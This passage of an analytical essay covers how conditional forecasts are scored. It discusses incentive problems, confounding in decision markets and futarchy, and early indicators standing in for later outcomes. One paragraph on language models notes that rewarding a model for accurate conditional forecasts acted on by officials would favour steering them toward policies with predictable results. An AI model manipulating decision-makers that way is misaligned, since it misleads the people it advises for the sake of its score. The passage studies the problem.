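A single adviser scored on accuracy can have a similar motive. Suppose a minister will adopt whichever of two policies has the better forecast, and the adviser believes the first has a 50% chance of success and the second 10%. An honest forecast leads the minister to the first policy, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser claims the first has only a 5% chance, the minister picks the second, which will probably fail, and the adviser's expected score improves to 0.09 because that outcome is easier to predict.

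Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision-maker takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy for every expert in a decision market. Boeken and colleagues have since proved a more general impossibility result for forecasts that influence what they predict. They distinguish conditional forecasts that are correct on the branches that can occur from those that are also correct on the branches that can't. The usual scoring rules can fail even for the first kind.

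Chen and colleagues found a way out, which is to leave part of the decision to chance. Every option must keep some probability of being chosen, and the decision-maker divides each score by that probability. If an option has a probability of 0.05 and the lottery picks it, its score is multiplied by 20. In symbols, if option *a* is chosen with probability *d*ₐ and the ordinary score for the forecast is *s*, the expert receives *s*/*d*ₐ. The expected contribution from option *a* is then

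*d*ₐ × (*s*/*d*ₐ) = *s*

The probability cancels out, so the expert gains nothing by changing it. In the hiring example, correcting A's forecast now adds 0.01 to the expert's score on average, however likely the manager is to hire A. Lowering B's forecast from 80% to 69% subtracts (0.80 − 0.69)² = 0.0121 on average, however unlikely the manager becomes to hire B. An expert who does both therefore loses 0.0021 on average, instead of gaining 0.01 by reporting honestly.

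Chen and colleagues also prove that the lottery is unavoidable. If two experts disagree only about an option that has no chance of being chosen, they expect the same score from any given report, so no payment can give each of them a strict reason to report what they believe. This is the same problem as with the cancelled branch, and it disappears only if the branch has some chance of happening.

### The price of acting at random

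The manager who gives A a 5% chance of being hired, while believing that B is better by ten percentage points, gives up half a point on average. That loss may be worth accepting to get honest forecasts. It is much harder to imagine a finance minister announcing a 5% chance of adopting the tax plan with the worse forecast, and then adopting it if the lottery picks it. Chen and colleagues concede that even the manager's promise to follow the lottery is "simply not credible". *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, provided they trust that every option has a real chance, but a government would struggle to earn that trust.

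Lowering the probabilities of the less favoured options makes the lottery less likely to pick one of them, but it raises the organiser's possible loss. Suppose an ordinary market could cost its organiser at most $1,000. If the lottery gives an option a 5% chance, the worst case is $20,000. At 0.1% it is $1 million, and it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues suggest setting the probabilities from the budget, by giving each option the smallest chance the decision-maker can afford and adding whatever is left to the favourite. With a budget of $20,000, each option would need at least a 5% chance, so the scheme could not handle more than 20 options.

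An option with a 5% chance of being chosen comes up about once in 20 decisions, and its score is then multiplied by 20. The result is right on average but very noisy, because multiplying a score doesn't add data. The theory also assumes that forecasters don't mind the risk.

The method is also hard to apply to ordinary conditional pairs. Dividing by the probability of the condition works when a decision-maker has set and announced that probability. Nobody knew the true chance that Ukraine would receive Taurus missiles, so there was no known probability to divide by. Choosing a policy by lottery also prevents the choice from depending on circumstances that affect the outcome.

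A simpler alternative is to ask one expert for a recommendation. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) also study this option in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, for cases where the expert can be given the same incentives as the decision-maker. Shared incentives remove the motive to mislead, but the expert doesn't forecast what each policy would do, so there is no record of accuracy to compare with anyone else's.

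### Language models and conditional questions

Language models could answer both branches of thousands of conditional pairs at little cost, but recent studies have mostly scored them on unconditional questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests them on 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for information. It compares them with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes", which can score well when most questions resolve the same way. The same comparison would be useful for conditional pairs, because many of the scored branches in the Conditional Cup were near-certainties.

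*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It takes questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark whose questions are unresolved when the models answer, and adds logically related versions, such as the opposite event or the same event with a different threshold. The answers can show whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, but the questions aren't about what happens if a government adopts a policy. No published study seems to have scored language models on conditional questions after the conditions have resolved.

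The incentive problem could also arise when developers train models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares scoring rules as training rewards, on questions about whether an event will occur by a given date. Such rewards are safe as long as the forecasts don't affect the outcomes. If developers instead rewarded a model for accurate conditional forecasts, and officials acted on those forecasts, the reward would favour steering officials towards policies with predictable results, as it did for the minister's adviser.

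A good test would use a decision that many places face separately. Suppose 200 cities vote on a drinks tax and 40 adopt it. Two models could each forecast what happens in every city with the tax and without it, and researchers would then score 40 of each model's forecasts with the tax and 160 without. By the same rule as before, 40 scored forecasts can separate the models only if they differ by about 32 percentage points on what happens with the tax. Asking more models, or asking each one more often, would not help, because only 40 cities adopt the tax.

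## When the gap between two conditional forecasts is not the policy's effect

With enough cities, scores can show which of two models better predicts obesity with and without a drinks tax. But even the better model's forecasts can make a tax that works look harmful, because whatever leads governments to adopt a policy may also affect the outcome. Statisticians call this *confounding*. The scores won't reveal it, because they measure how well the models predict obesity, not the tax's effect.

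### A mask mandate in two kinds of epidemic

In this invented example, severe and mild epidemics are equally likely. Governments order people to wear masks in most severe epidemics and few mild ones, and the order helps in both.

| Epidemic | Share with a mandate | Chance of high deaths without a mandate | Chance of high deaths with a mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 80% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
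| Mild | 20% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Before anyone knows which kind of epidemic is coming, a forecaster has to give the probability of high deaths if there is a mandate, and if there isn't. Out of 100 epidemics, 40 severe ones and 10 mild ones will have a mandate, so four in five epidemics with a mandate are severe. The correct forecast is

P(high deaths | mandate) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

Of the 50 epidemics without a mandate, only 10 are severe:

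P(high deaths | no mandate) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The *interventional forecasts*, which a policymaker needs, are different. If someone imposes or forbids the mandate whatever the epidemic, half of the epidemics are severe in either case:

P(high deaths | do(mandate)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

P(high deaths | do(no mandate)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

The mandate cuts the chance of high deaths by 20 percentage points, but the correct conditional forecast of high deaths is 16 points higher with a mandate than without one. The 36-point difference comes from severity. Epidemics with a mandate are 60 points more likely to be severe than those without one, and severe epidemics are 60 points more likely to cause high deaths than other epidemics, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

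The Brier score favours the pair of forecasts that misleads about the mandate's effect. A forecaster who reports 0.58 and 0.42 expects a score of 0.244, the best possible for anyone who can't tell in advance which kind of epidemic is coming. A forecaster who reports the interventional figures, 0.40 and 0.60, shows the mandate's true effect but expects 0.276, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. After about 120 scored epidemics, the first forecaster's lead would reach twice its standard error.

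Weaker confounding can hide an effect without reversing it. If governments imposed mandates in two thirds of severe epidemics and one third of mild ones, both conditional forecasts would be exactly 0.50, and the mandate would appear to have no effect.

### A pause on AI training

*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a blog post from FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts, gives a real example from 2026. FutureSearch asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an event, caused primarily by AI, to which people attribute more than $1 billion in damages. The model gave this a 62% chance if US legislation imposed a pause on training frontier (the most capable) AI models before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not.

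The model's explanation for the gap was that a shock would probably cause both the pause and the damage. Its estimated chance of a pause was only 1.5%, on the reasoning that Congress and the administration would reverse course so quickly only if something had gone badly wrong. A world with a pause is therefore "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". Reading the gap as an effect would wrongly imply that a pause makes an AI disaster nearly eight times as likely. Severity has the same role in the mandate example as the shock does here.

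FutureSearch considers the forecast well reasoned and blames the question, which seems right. The example comes from a company introducing a product meant to fix the problem, and one question put to one model can't show how often models' conditional forecasts mislead. The post also doesn't give the model's estimate for a pause imposed without a shock. But a policymaker who saw only the two percentages could easily have taken them as a case against the pause.

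A policy can also have an effect when the two forecasts are the same. FutureSearch's guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells users that if the forecasts are nearly identical, the condition "does not actually bear on the outcome". That holds for prediction, but in the version of the mandate example where both forecasts are 0.50, the mandate still cuts the chance of high deaths by 20 percentage points.

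### The dispute over futarchy

Confounding matters most when forecasts determine which policy is adopted. Under *futarchy*, Hanson's plan for government by decision market, voters choose the goals and the government adopts whichever policies the markets expect to serve them best. Critics have argued for over a decade that such markets measure something other than a policy's effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), an early version of the argument, gives an example of a society that makes the wrong decision by following its markets.

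The most persistent critic is the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight. In 2022, a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and implied a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that these prices would make sense even if a no-fly zone had no effect of its own and merely revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and so more likely to take other risks. Dynomight still thought traders probably did expect a no-fly zone to lead to escalation.

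Settling the condition before the outcome removes only part of the problem. Traders can bet on what a company's share price will be in two years if it fires its chief executive next month, so a later fall in the price can't be the reason for the firing. But if there are rumours that a new owner hates the chief executive and would wreck the company out of spite, a firing would suggest that the rumours are true. Traders could then predict a lower price if the chief executive is fired, even if everyone thinks the chief executive is terrible.

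Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision and no official's hidden motives are involved. The example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

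Coin A is the better choice by one point. But traders who expect to learn the truth about coin B before the close should pay more for B. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the traders will collect. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser won't flip it and the traders will get their money back. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market, with the truth about coin B due a day before the close. Traders quickly bid coin B up to about 90%.

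By the close, the truth was out and the price was no longer misleading. So Dynomight proposed another version in a later post, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. In this one, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 every day. A 1 ends the market at once, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number does nothing. The market is now equally likely to end before the truth comes out as after it. If *p* is the chance that coin B always lands heads, and its price *U* is higher than coin A's, a contract on B is worth

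*U* = ½*p* + ½[*p* + (1 − *p*)*U*], which gives *U* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)

The last term is the refund. With *p* = 0.59, coin B's price is about 74 cents, so whenever the market ends early, the organiser flips coin B, even though it is one percentage point worse than coin A. The mistake can be much larger. With *p* = 0.45, coin B would trade at about 62 cents, still above coin A, despite being 15 points worse.

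Hanson agrees that both coin markets produce badly biased prices. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then someone decides. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he states the general rule that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. In the mandate example, the government knows how severe the epidemic is when it decides, but the forecasters didn't know this when they made their forecasts. If the forecasters had waited until the severity was public, they would have said 0.7 with a mandate and 0.9 without one in a severe epidemic, and the gap would have been the mandate's effect.

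Hanson therefore wants officials and their advisers either to publish what they know or to trade in the market. He also wants officials to announce the moment of decision in advance and look only at prices from just before it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would open a market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

He also argues that the problem is rare. In an example he designed as a worst case, a board knows exactly what the company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while speculators know only a range. The prices favor keeping an executive whom the board should dismiss. Hanson then draws other relationships between the two values and finds that most of them don't produce this error. This shows that the bias needs particular conditions, but not how often real decisions meet them. A newsletter about Manifold, *Manifold becomes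 a battleground for a long-standing debate*, likewise calls the coin market artificial, because traders knew the exact odds and that the truth about one option would come out before the close. But for the bias to appear, traders only need to expect relevant news before the decision, and in an epidemic such news usually arrives.

The two sides still disagree about whether prices are reliable when no news is due. Dynomight argues that a trader should treat the closing price as news, since it reflects what other traders know. Someone who thinks a coin has a 40% chance of heads should pay a little more than 40 cents if the bet is refunded unless the price closes above 50 cents. A commenter on the post replied that the incentive to pay extra fades for an option that is about to win, because a refund is then unlikely, and concluded that the best option should still have the highest price. The second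 coin market is a counterexample, at least where news may or may not arrive in time. When Dynomight asked whether market prices converge in general to causal probabilities, Hanson answered that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind of probability, but did not say which kind.

Dynomight proves that if the organiser cancels all bets whenever the price ends below some level, no payout formula can make traders always bid what they believe. Traders who disagree only about what would happen in the cases where bets are cancelled would make the same bids. Chen and colleagues' lottery solves this problem.

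Dynomight's objection applies whenever the decision will depend on something relevant that traders don't yet know. Hanson's defence works only if the deciders share their information, the moment of decision is fixed, and no new information arrives in between. A company board voting on a set date might meet these conditions. Congress voting on a training pause would not, since it has hundreds of members and, if Claude Opus 5 was right, would act only after an event that nobody can schedule. Forecasting platforms usually ask conditional questions weeks or months before anyone decides, so a forecaster's record on them will mostly come from cases where Dynomight's objection applies.

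### Turning a conditional question into a causal one

Adopting a policy at random always makes the gap between the forecasts match the policy's effect, as Dynomight notes. If governments tossed a coin over each mandate, the correct conditional forecasts would be 0.40 and 0.60. Only some decisions need to be random. In one scheme, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely, perhaps using the market's prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides.

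*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* goes further and proposes cancelling 99.9% of markets. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for.) Traders would then need stakes a thousand times larger to justify their effort, so a $10,000 subsidy would have to become $10 million. The post argues that an insurer could provide this for little more than $10,000, since the money would almost never be paid out. Commenters doubted that traders would tie up so much money in bets that almost never count, and worried that manipulation would become cheap. Another commenter pointed out that the scheme works only if the decision-maker agrees to it. For example, someone who wants to know how they would fare if Apple sued them can't make Apple sue at random.

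Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a government would otherwise adopt, which should do less harm than adopting bad ones. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the market would need to be conditional on the decision having been random. In the mandate example, it would. Mixing the random rejections with all the other epidemics without a mandate would raise the forecast for "no mandate" only from 0.42 to 0.44. Among epidemics whose mandate was randomly rejected, 80% are severe, the same share as among those with a mandate. The correct forecast for them is 0.78, against 0.58 with a mandate, which gives the true effect of 20 points.

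Where nobody will randomise, forecasters can condition on the common cause as well as the policy. They would answer four questions, one for each combination of severity and mandate, and then average over severity:

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, *z*) × P(*z*)

Here *z* is the kind of epidemic. With a mandate, this gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40, which is the correct value. Each of the four forecasts can resolve, so they can still be scored under this remedy. However, two of them rarely resolve, because only one epidemic in ten is severe and has no mandate, and only one in ten is mild and has one.

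The method assumes that *z* includes every common cause and is measured accurately. If early tests put one epidemic in five in the wrong category, the mandate would still appear to raise the chance of high deaths by about 6 percentage points within each category. *z* must also be measured before the mandate can affect it. If officials classified epidemics by peak infections, a severe epidemic that a mandate had made mild would be counted as mild, and the comparison would miss that benefit. Dynomight lists this remedy but dislikes it, because finding all the right variables is usually hard and sometimes impossible.

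To avoid needing a list of causes, we can instead ask forecasters what would happen if the government acted immediately, with all else equal, as in the carbon-tax example. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose this for mask mandates and compare the answer with a baseline forecast. Acting immediately matters because people in March 2020 forecasting the effect of a mandate beginning in March 2021 would first have had to imagine every state the pandemic might be in by then.

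The estimated effect depends on the baseline. Karger and colleagues use the ordinary forecast, which allows for the chance that the government will adopt the policy later. In the invented example that forecast is 0.50, because half of all epidemics get a mandate, so imposing one now appears to cut the chance of high deaths by only 10 percentage points. This is the right figure for judging how much an immediate mandate adds to what governments would do anyway. To estimate the effect of a mandate compared with no mandate, forecasters also need to answer a third question, described in the paper, about what happens without one.

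Since these answers can never be checked against an outcome, the paper's method rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. The question also assumes that forecasters can ignore the politics when told to, but no outcome will show whether a forecaster still considered what would lead to a mandate.

FutureSearch uses the same approach with an AI forecaster. For its "decision forecasts", it adds a paragraph to the question telling the model to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to forecast the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical. Unlike the instruction to hold all else equal, this paragraph tells the model not to hold other people's behaviour fixed. If a public grant attracts other funders, for example, that counts as part of its effect. The two instructions are compatible if "all else equal" applies to the circumstances that led to the decision,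 not its consequences.

The company says that its method requires four conditions:

- One specific person makes the decision. With a committee, the forecaster starts to think about what would bring its members to agree.
- That person supplies the relevant context.
- The decision comes soon, so the forecaster doesn't have to predict how the world will change first.
- The decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise "no" may only mean "not this month".

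The second and third conditions closely resemble Hanson's advice about informed traders and announced timing. Grants fit all four conditions quite well, but most policies don't. A legislative pause on AI training fails at least the first, and FutureSearch says it did not fix that example. The company's documentation is less cautious, since *Forecast a Decision* recommends the tool whenever someone makes the decision, including "a regulator or a government".

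A FutureSearch employee's case study, *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, applies the method to 18 proposals for AI safety work. It explains that a donation is itself evidence that a project will succeed, since a donor wouldn't fund a project they expected to fail. For the campaign group ControlAI, the tool gave a 39% chance of success by the end of 2028 with no grant, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. For a charity that supports journalism about AI, the forecast rose only from 78% to 81% if it received its full request. These differences are plausible, but we can check only the forecast for the amount actually given, and only once the outcome is known.

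FutureSearch calls its underlying forecaster "validated" and points to its track record, but the post includes no scored test of the causal forecasts. Based on the reasoning it has observed, the company says these forecasts appear to work as well as advice from a great human forecaster. Reading the reasoning is a sensible check, and it exposed the problem with the training pause, but it doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size.

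### What accurate conditional forecasts reveal about causal judgement

Three forecasters could all give the correct 58% and 42% in the mandate example but disagree about what mandates do. The first believes that mandates cut the chance of high deaths by 20 points and that governments impose them mostly in severe epidemics. The second believes that mandates do nothing and that severity explains the whole gap. The third believes that governments ignore severity and that mandates raise the chance of high deaths by 16 points. Their scores will be identical as long as governments keep choosing mandates in the same way.

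A record of accurate conditional forecasts therefore shows that a forecaster knows which outcomes accompany which policies. This is useful to a hospital manager, who must prepare for whatever follows a mandate but has no say in whether there is one. A health minister needs to know which of the three forecasters is right about the mandate's effect, and the record can't show that. A poor record is also weak evidence against someone's causal judgement, since a forecaster may understand the effects of masks well but be wrong about when governments mandate them.

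The three forecasters would give different forecasts if governments changed how they choose policies. If a new law required mandates in some regions and banned them in others, regardless of severity, the first forecaster would say 40% with a mandate and 60% without, the second would say 50% for both, and the third would still say 58% and 42%. Staying accurate through a change like this is much better evidence of causal judgement than a longer record under the old rules. Similarly, if an AI model is trained on scored conditional questions that all come from a period when governments chose policies in the same way, the training rewards all three views of masks equally.

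## Using early indicators to stand in for later outcomes

Nobody can score a forecast of a city's 2031 obesity rate until 2031, even if the city chose its drinks tax by lottery. Researchers who can't wait that long use an *indicator*, an early outcome that stands in for the later one. Medical researchers call this a surrogate. Cancer researchers measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe, and economists who study schools measure test scores because earnings take decades. In the drinks-tax chain, purchases and calorie intake are possible indicators of obesity.

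### What an indicator has to capture

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard criterion for when an indicator can stand in for an outcome in 1989. Once we know the indicator, also knowing whether someone received the treatment should not help us predict the outcome. Suppose the treatment is a tax on sugary drinks, the indicator is the sugar an adult gets from those drinks, and the outcome is weight. Two similar adults who each get 20 grams a day, one in a city with the tax and one in a city without it, should have the same expected weight. For that to hold, the tax must affect weight only through sugar from those drinks, and the link between that sugar and weight must be the same with or without the tax.

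If the link is a straight line, the policy's effect splits into two parts:

Effect on outcome = (effect on indicator × slope) + direct effect

The slope is the change in the outcome caused by one more unit of the indicator. The direct effect is the policy's effect on the outcome by all other routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tax cuts sugar from taxed drinks by 10 grams a day and that each daily gram adds 0.2 kilograms to an adult's weight. Based on the indicator alone, the predicted change is −10 × 0.2 = −2 kilograms. But people also switch to beer, fruit juice and sweets, which adds 3 kilograms. The true change is −2 + 3 = +1 kilogram, so the tax makes people heavier. An indicator that covered calories from all food and drink would have reflected the substitution.

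The slope has to be causal, and surveys may get it wrong. People who drink a lot of soda may also exercise less, so a survey could show 0.2 kilograms per gram when cutting out a gram would take off only 0.05 kilograms. Assigning the tax at random doesn't solve this, because people still choose how much to drink. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, a 2024 paper, points out that such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects even when the indicators capture every route by which a policy affects the outcome.

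### The surrogate paradox

The drinks-tax example is a case of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a policy improves the indicator, and a better indicator goes with a better outcome, yet the policy makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia worked out in 2007 when this can happen. VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between indicator and outcome doesn't generally prevent it, as *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts. Knowing that the indicator has a beneficial causal effect on the outcome isn't enough to rule out the paradox either, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016). The paradox arises in the drinks-tax example even though sugar does cause weight gain.

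VanderWeele proposed three questions to ask about any indicator, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists for medical use:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the indicator?
- Might confounding explain the association between the indicator and the outcome?
- Might the treatment change the indicator in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

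The least obvious risk is affecting the wrong people. A streaming service might have equal numbers of loyal and wavering subscribers. A redesign leads the loyal ones, who would never cancel, to watch five more hours a week. The waverers watch one hour less, and each lost hour raises their chance of cancelling by four percentage points. Average viewing rises by two hours, but the overall cancellation rate also rises by two percentage points, even though the redesign affects cancellations only through viewing.

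*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, higher readings on the indicator must go with better outcomes, both with and without the treatment. Second, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of readings upwards, not just the average. Third, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same reading. The redesign violates the second condition if the waverers were watching least to begin with. The drinks tax violates the third, because people in the taxed city are heavier than untaxed people with the same reading. Researchers can check the second condition as soon as the early results arrive, but they have to wait for the outcomes to check the third.

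### Heart drugs that suppressed the indicator

The standard real example is the use of drugs to suppress ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These arrhythmias are associated with cardiac death, and drugs such as flecainide suppress them, so doctors had good reason to expect that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this in people with a recent heart attack and frequent extra heartbeats.

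*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial in which 755 patients received flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 received a placebo. The organisers stopped the trial after following patients for an average of ten months, because those on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Their risk of death from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times as high. The drugs did suppress extra heartbeats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. A follow-up trial of another drug, which ended in 1992, also found higher mortality.

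A forecaster who gave a 95% chance that flecainide would suppress extra heartbeats would have earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025 on that question, but the forecast would not have helped a patient decide whether to take the drug.

A smaller trial of a related drug, lorcainide, had the additional problem that patients who died had no heart recordings to count. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how Cowley and colleagues gave the drug to 48 patients and a placebo to 47. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for monitoring had severe arrhythmias, against 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug was an effective treatment for arrhythmia. By then nine lorcainide patients had died, compared with one on placebo. The drug's results may have looked better partly because some of the sickest patients were missing from them. An evaluation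 of a job-training scheme could go wrong in the same way if it looked only at the wages of people in work.

### Combining indicators into an index

A single indicator will usually miss some of the routes by which a policy works. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine many of them. Their method uses two datasets, neither of which could answer the question alone:

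| Dataset | Who was treated | Early indicators | Later outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment | Known | Known | Missing |
| Observational | Missing | Known | Known |

Both datasets may also include background characteristics such as age. The method has three steps:

1. In the observational dataset, fit a model that predicts the later outcome from the early indicators and background characteristics. Its prediction is the *surrogate index*.
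2. Use the model to predict the later outcome of every person in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treated group.

With a linear model and random assignment, researchers can estimate the effect on the later outcome by multiplying the effect on each indicator by its coefficient and adding the results. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older data, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

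As well as Prentice's criterion, the method requires *comparability*, meaning that people with the same indicators and characteristics have the same expected outcome in both datasets. This is doubtful in an example from a World Bank blog post, where researchers run a job-training trial in Guatemala but estimate the link between early and later employment from Mexican records. Athey and colleagues prove that the method's assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets alone.

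Athey and colleagues could test the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work, because researchers had followed participants in a randomised trial for nine years. They used the Riverside site, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls, as the experiment and set aside its long-run results. They fitted the index to data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The indicators were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the early quarters.

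The Riverside programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over the full 36 quarters. The table compares each of the index's estimates of that effect with the average effect measured up to the same point, in percentage points.

| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index | Average effect so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

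After a year and a half, the index was close to the effect measured over nine years. Projecting the early effect forward unchanged would have given nearly twice that effect. The index was also more precise than the long-run measurement, with a standard error of 0.6 points against 1.2. For earnings, the index after six quarters gave an effect of $239 a quarter, and the measured effect was $249.

The test was easier than it sounds, because the 36-quarter average includes the six quarters that went into the index, and those account for about 30% of the total effect. But the prediction is still close when those quarters are excluded from both figures. Over the remaining 30 quarters, the index predicted an effect of roughly 5.0 points, and the measured effect was roughly 5.3.

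A more serious problem is knowing how many quarters of data are enough. An analyst with data from only the first three quarters would have estimated an effect of 4.2 points, with a standard error of 0.4. That estimate looks precise but is a third too low. Athey and colleagues could tell that three quarters were too few because they had the long-run outcomes. Among people with the same record over the first three quarters, those in the programme later worked more than those outside it. Among people with the same record over six quarters, that difference almost disappeared.

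The comparability assumption failed the test even with six quarters of early data. The employment rate in Riverside was about one percentage point lower than among similar people elsewhere with the same early record. This may have done little harm, because a gap that is the same for the treated and control groups cancels out when the two are compared.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Without Prentice's criterion, the data from six quarters are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies of the same kind of programme, with GAIN as the first entry.

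### Tests on more experiments

Technology companies have many more experiments to test the method on. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses 200 randomised experiments at Netflix with 1,098 versions of its recommendation algorithms. It predicts each version's effect on an outcome over 63 days from the same outcome over the first 14. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the full measurements about 95% of the time.

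That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the full measurements showed no significant effect, and always predicting "no effect" would have matched all of those. Launch decisions are more informative. The index identified 65% of the versions that Netflix would have launched after 63 days because they had a significant positive effect. The full measurement also supported 79% of the versions that the index recommended, and none of the recommended versions turned out to be significantly harmful.

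Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good versions is acceptable because a company that runs two-week tests can run more of them. Running about 53% more tests would make up the loss. A government deciding on one tax can't do the same. The outcomes were also close together in time, with the first 14 days making up 22% of the period the index was predicting.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covers a longer period, using an index to estimate effects on 18-month revenue. After the first month, these estimates were indistinguishable from the measured effects. Choosing whom to target directly from revenue over one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

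The method did worse in the study closest to public policy. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine randomised trials in developing countries. The trials tested interventions such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and followed people for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, the researchers fitted the index on the control group, hid the long-run outcomes and compared the index's estimate with the measured effect.

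The average measured effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated it by about 0.05 on average, so it captured little more than half of the effect. Using every available indicator instead of the single best one reduced the shortfall only from 0.059 to 0.049. The researchers attribute the shortfall mainly to the surveys missing some of the ways the programmes helped people. In an earlier version of the study, which covered only cash transfers in Colombia, the method worked well over five years but poorly over ten, when fewer indicators were available.

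The index seemed to underestimate larger effects by more. When Bernard and colleagues plotted its estimates against the measured effects, the average slope was 0.3, whereas a perfect index would have given a slope of 1. Random error in the measured effects may explain part of this gap, because it flattens such a line. The researchers tried to rule that out by plotting the index's error against the measured effect, but the slope of that plot always equals the original slope minus one, so it adds no new evidence. The average shortfall is more trustworthy, because random errors tend to cancel in an average.

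Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That seems sensible for programmes whose unmeasured effects are probably good, like most of the nine they studied, but it would have been disastrous for flecainide because the drug's unmeasured effect was to kill people.

### Predicting the indicator and judging what it means

To forecast a policy's later effect from an indicator, a forecaster has to predict the indicator's value and judge how far it bears on the outcome. Only the predicted value can be scored soon. In the invented drinks-tax example, one forecaster might expect sugar from taxed drinks to fall by 8 grams instead of 10, but foresee that substitution will add 3 kilograms. Her estimate of the weight change is −1.6 + 3 = +1.4 kilograms, close to the true +1. Another forecaster, who predicts the 10 grams exactly but overlooks substitution,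 will get a better early score even though he wrongly concludes that the tax works, reducing weight by 2 kilograms.

The development trials suggest that this is a problem in practice. Bernard and colleagues did not find that the index's error depended on how accurately the model predicted long-run outcomes in the control group. An analyst who chose the index that predicted those outcomes most accurately would therefore have had little reason to expect a better estimate of the policy's effect.

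Researchers can score judgement about later effects without waiting a decade by using trials that are already well under way. David Rhys Bernard did this with seven randomised trials whose 5- to 10-year results were about to become available. Forecasters could see only the early results, typically from about two years in. A forecast of the effect in year ten was therefore an eight-year forecast, but he could score it within months.

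*I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, his Manifund funding page for part of the project, summarises the results. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people. The forecasters also beat the academics on the log score, a proper scoring rule that takes account of the whole range of effects a person considers likely, but their central estimates were no closer to the truth than the academics'. Their advantage seems to have come largely from better calibration, although all three groups were overconfident.

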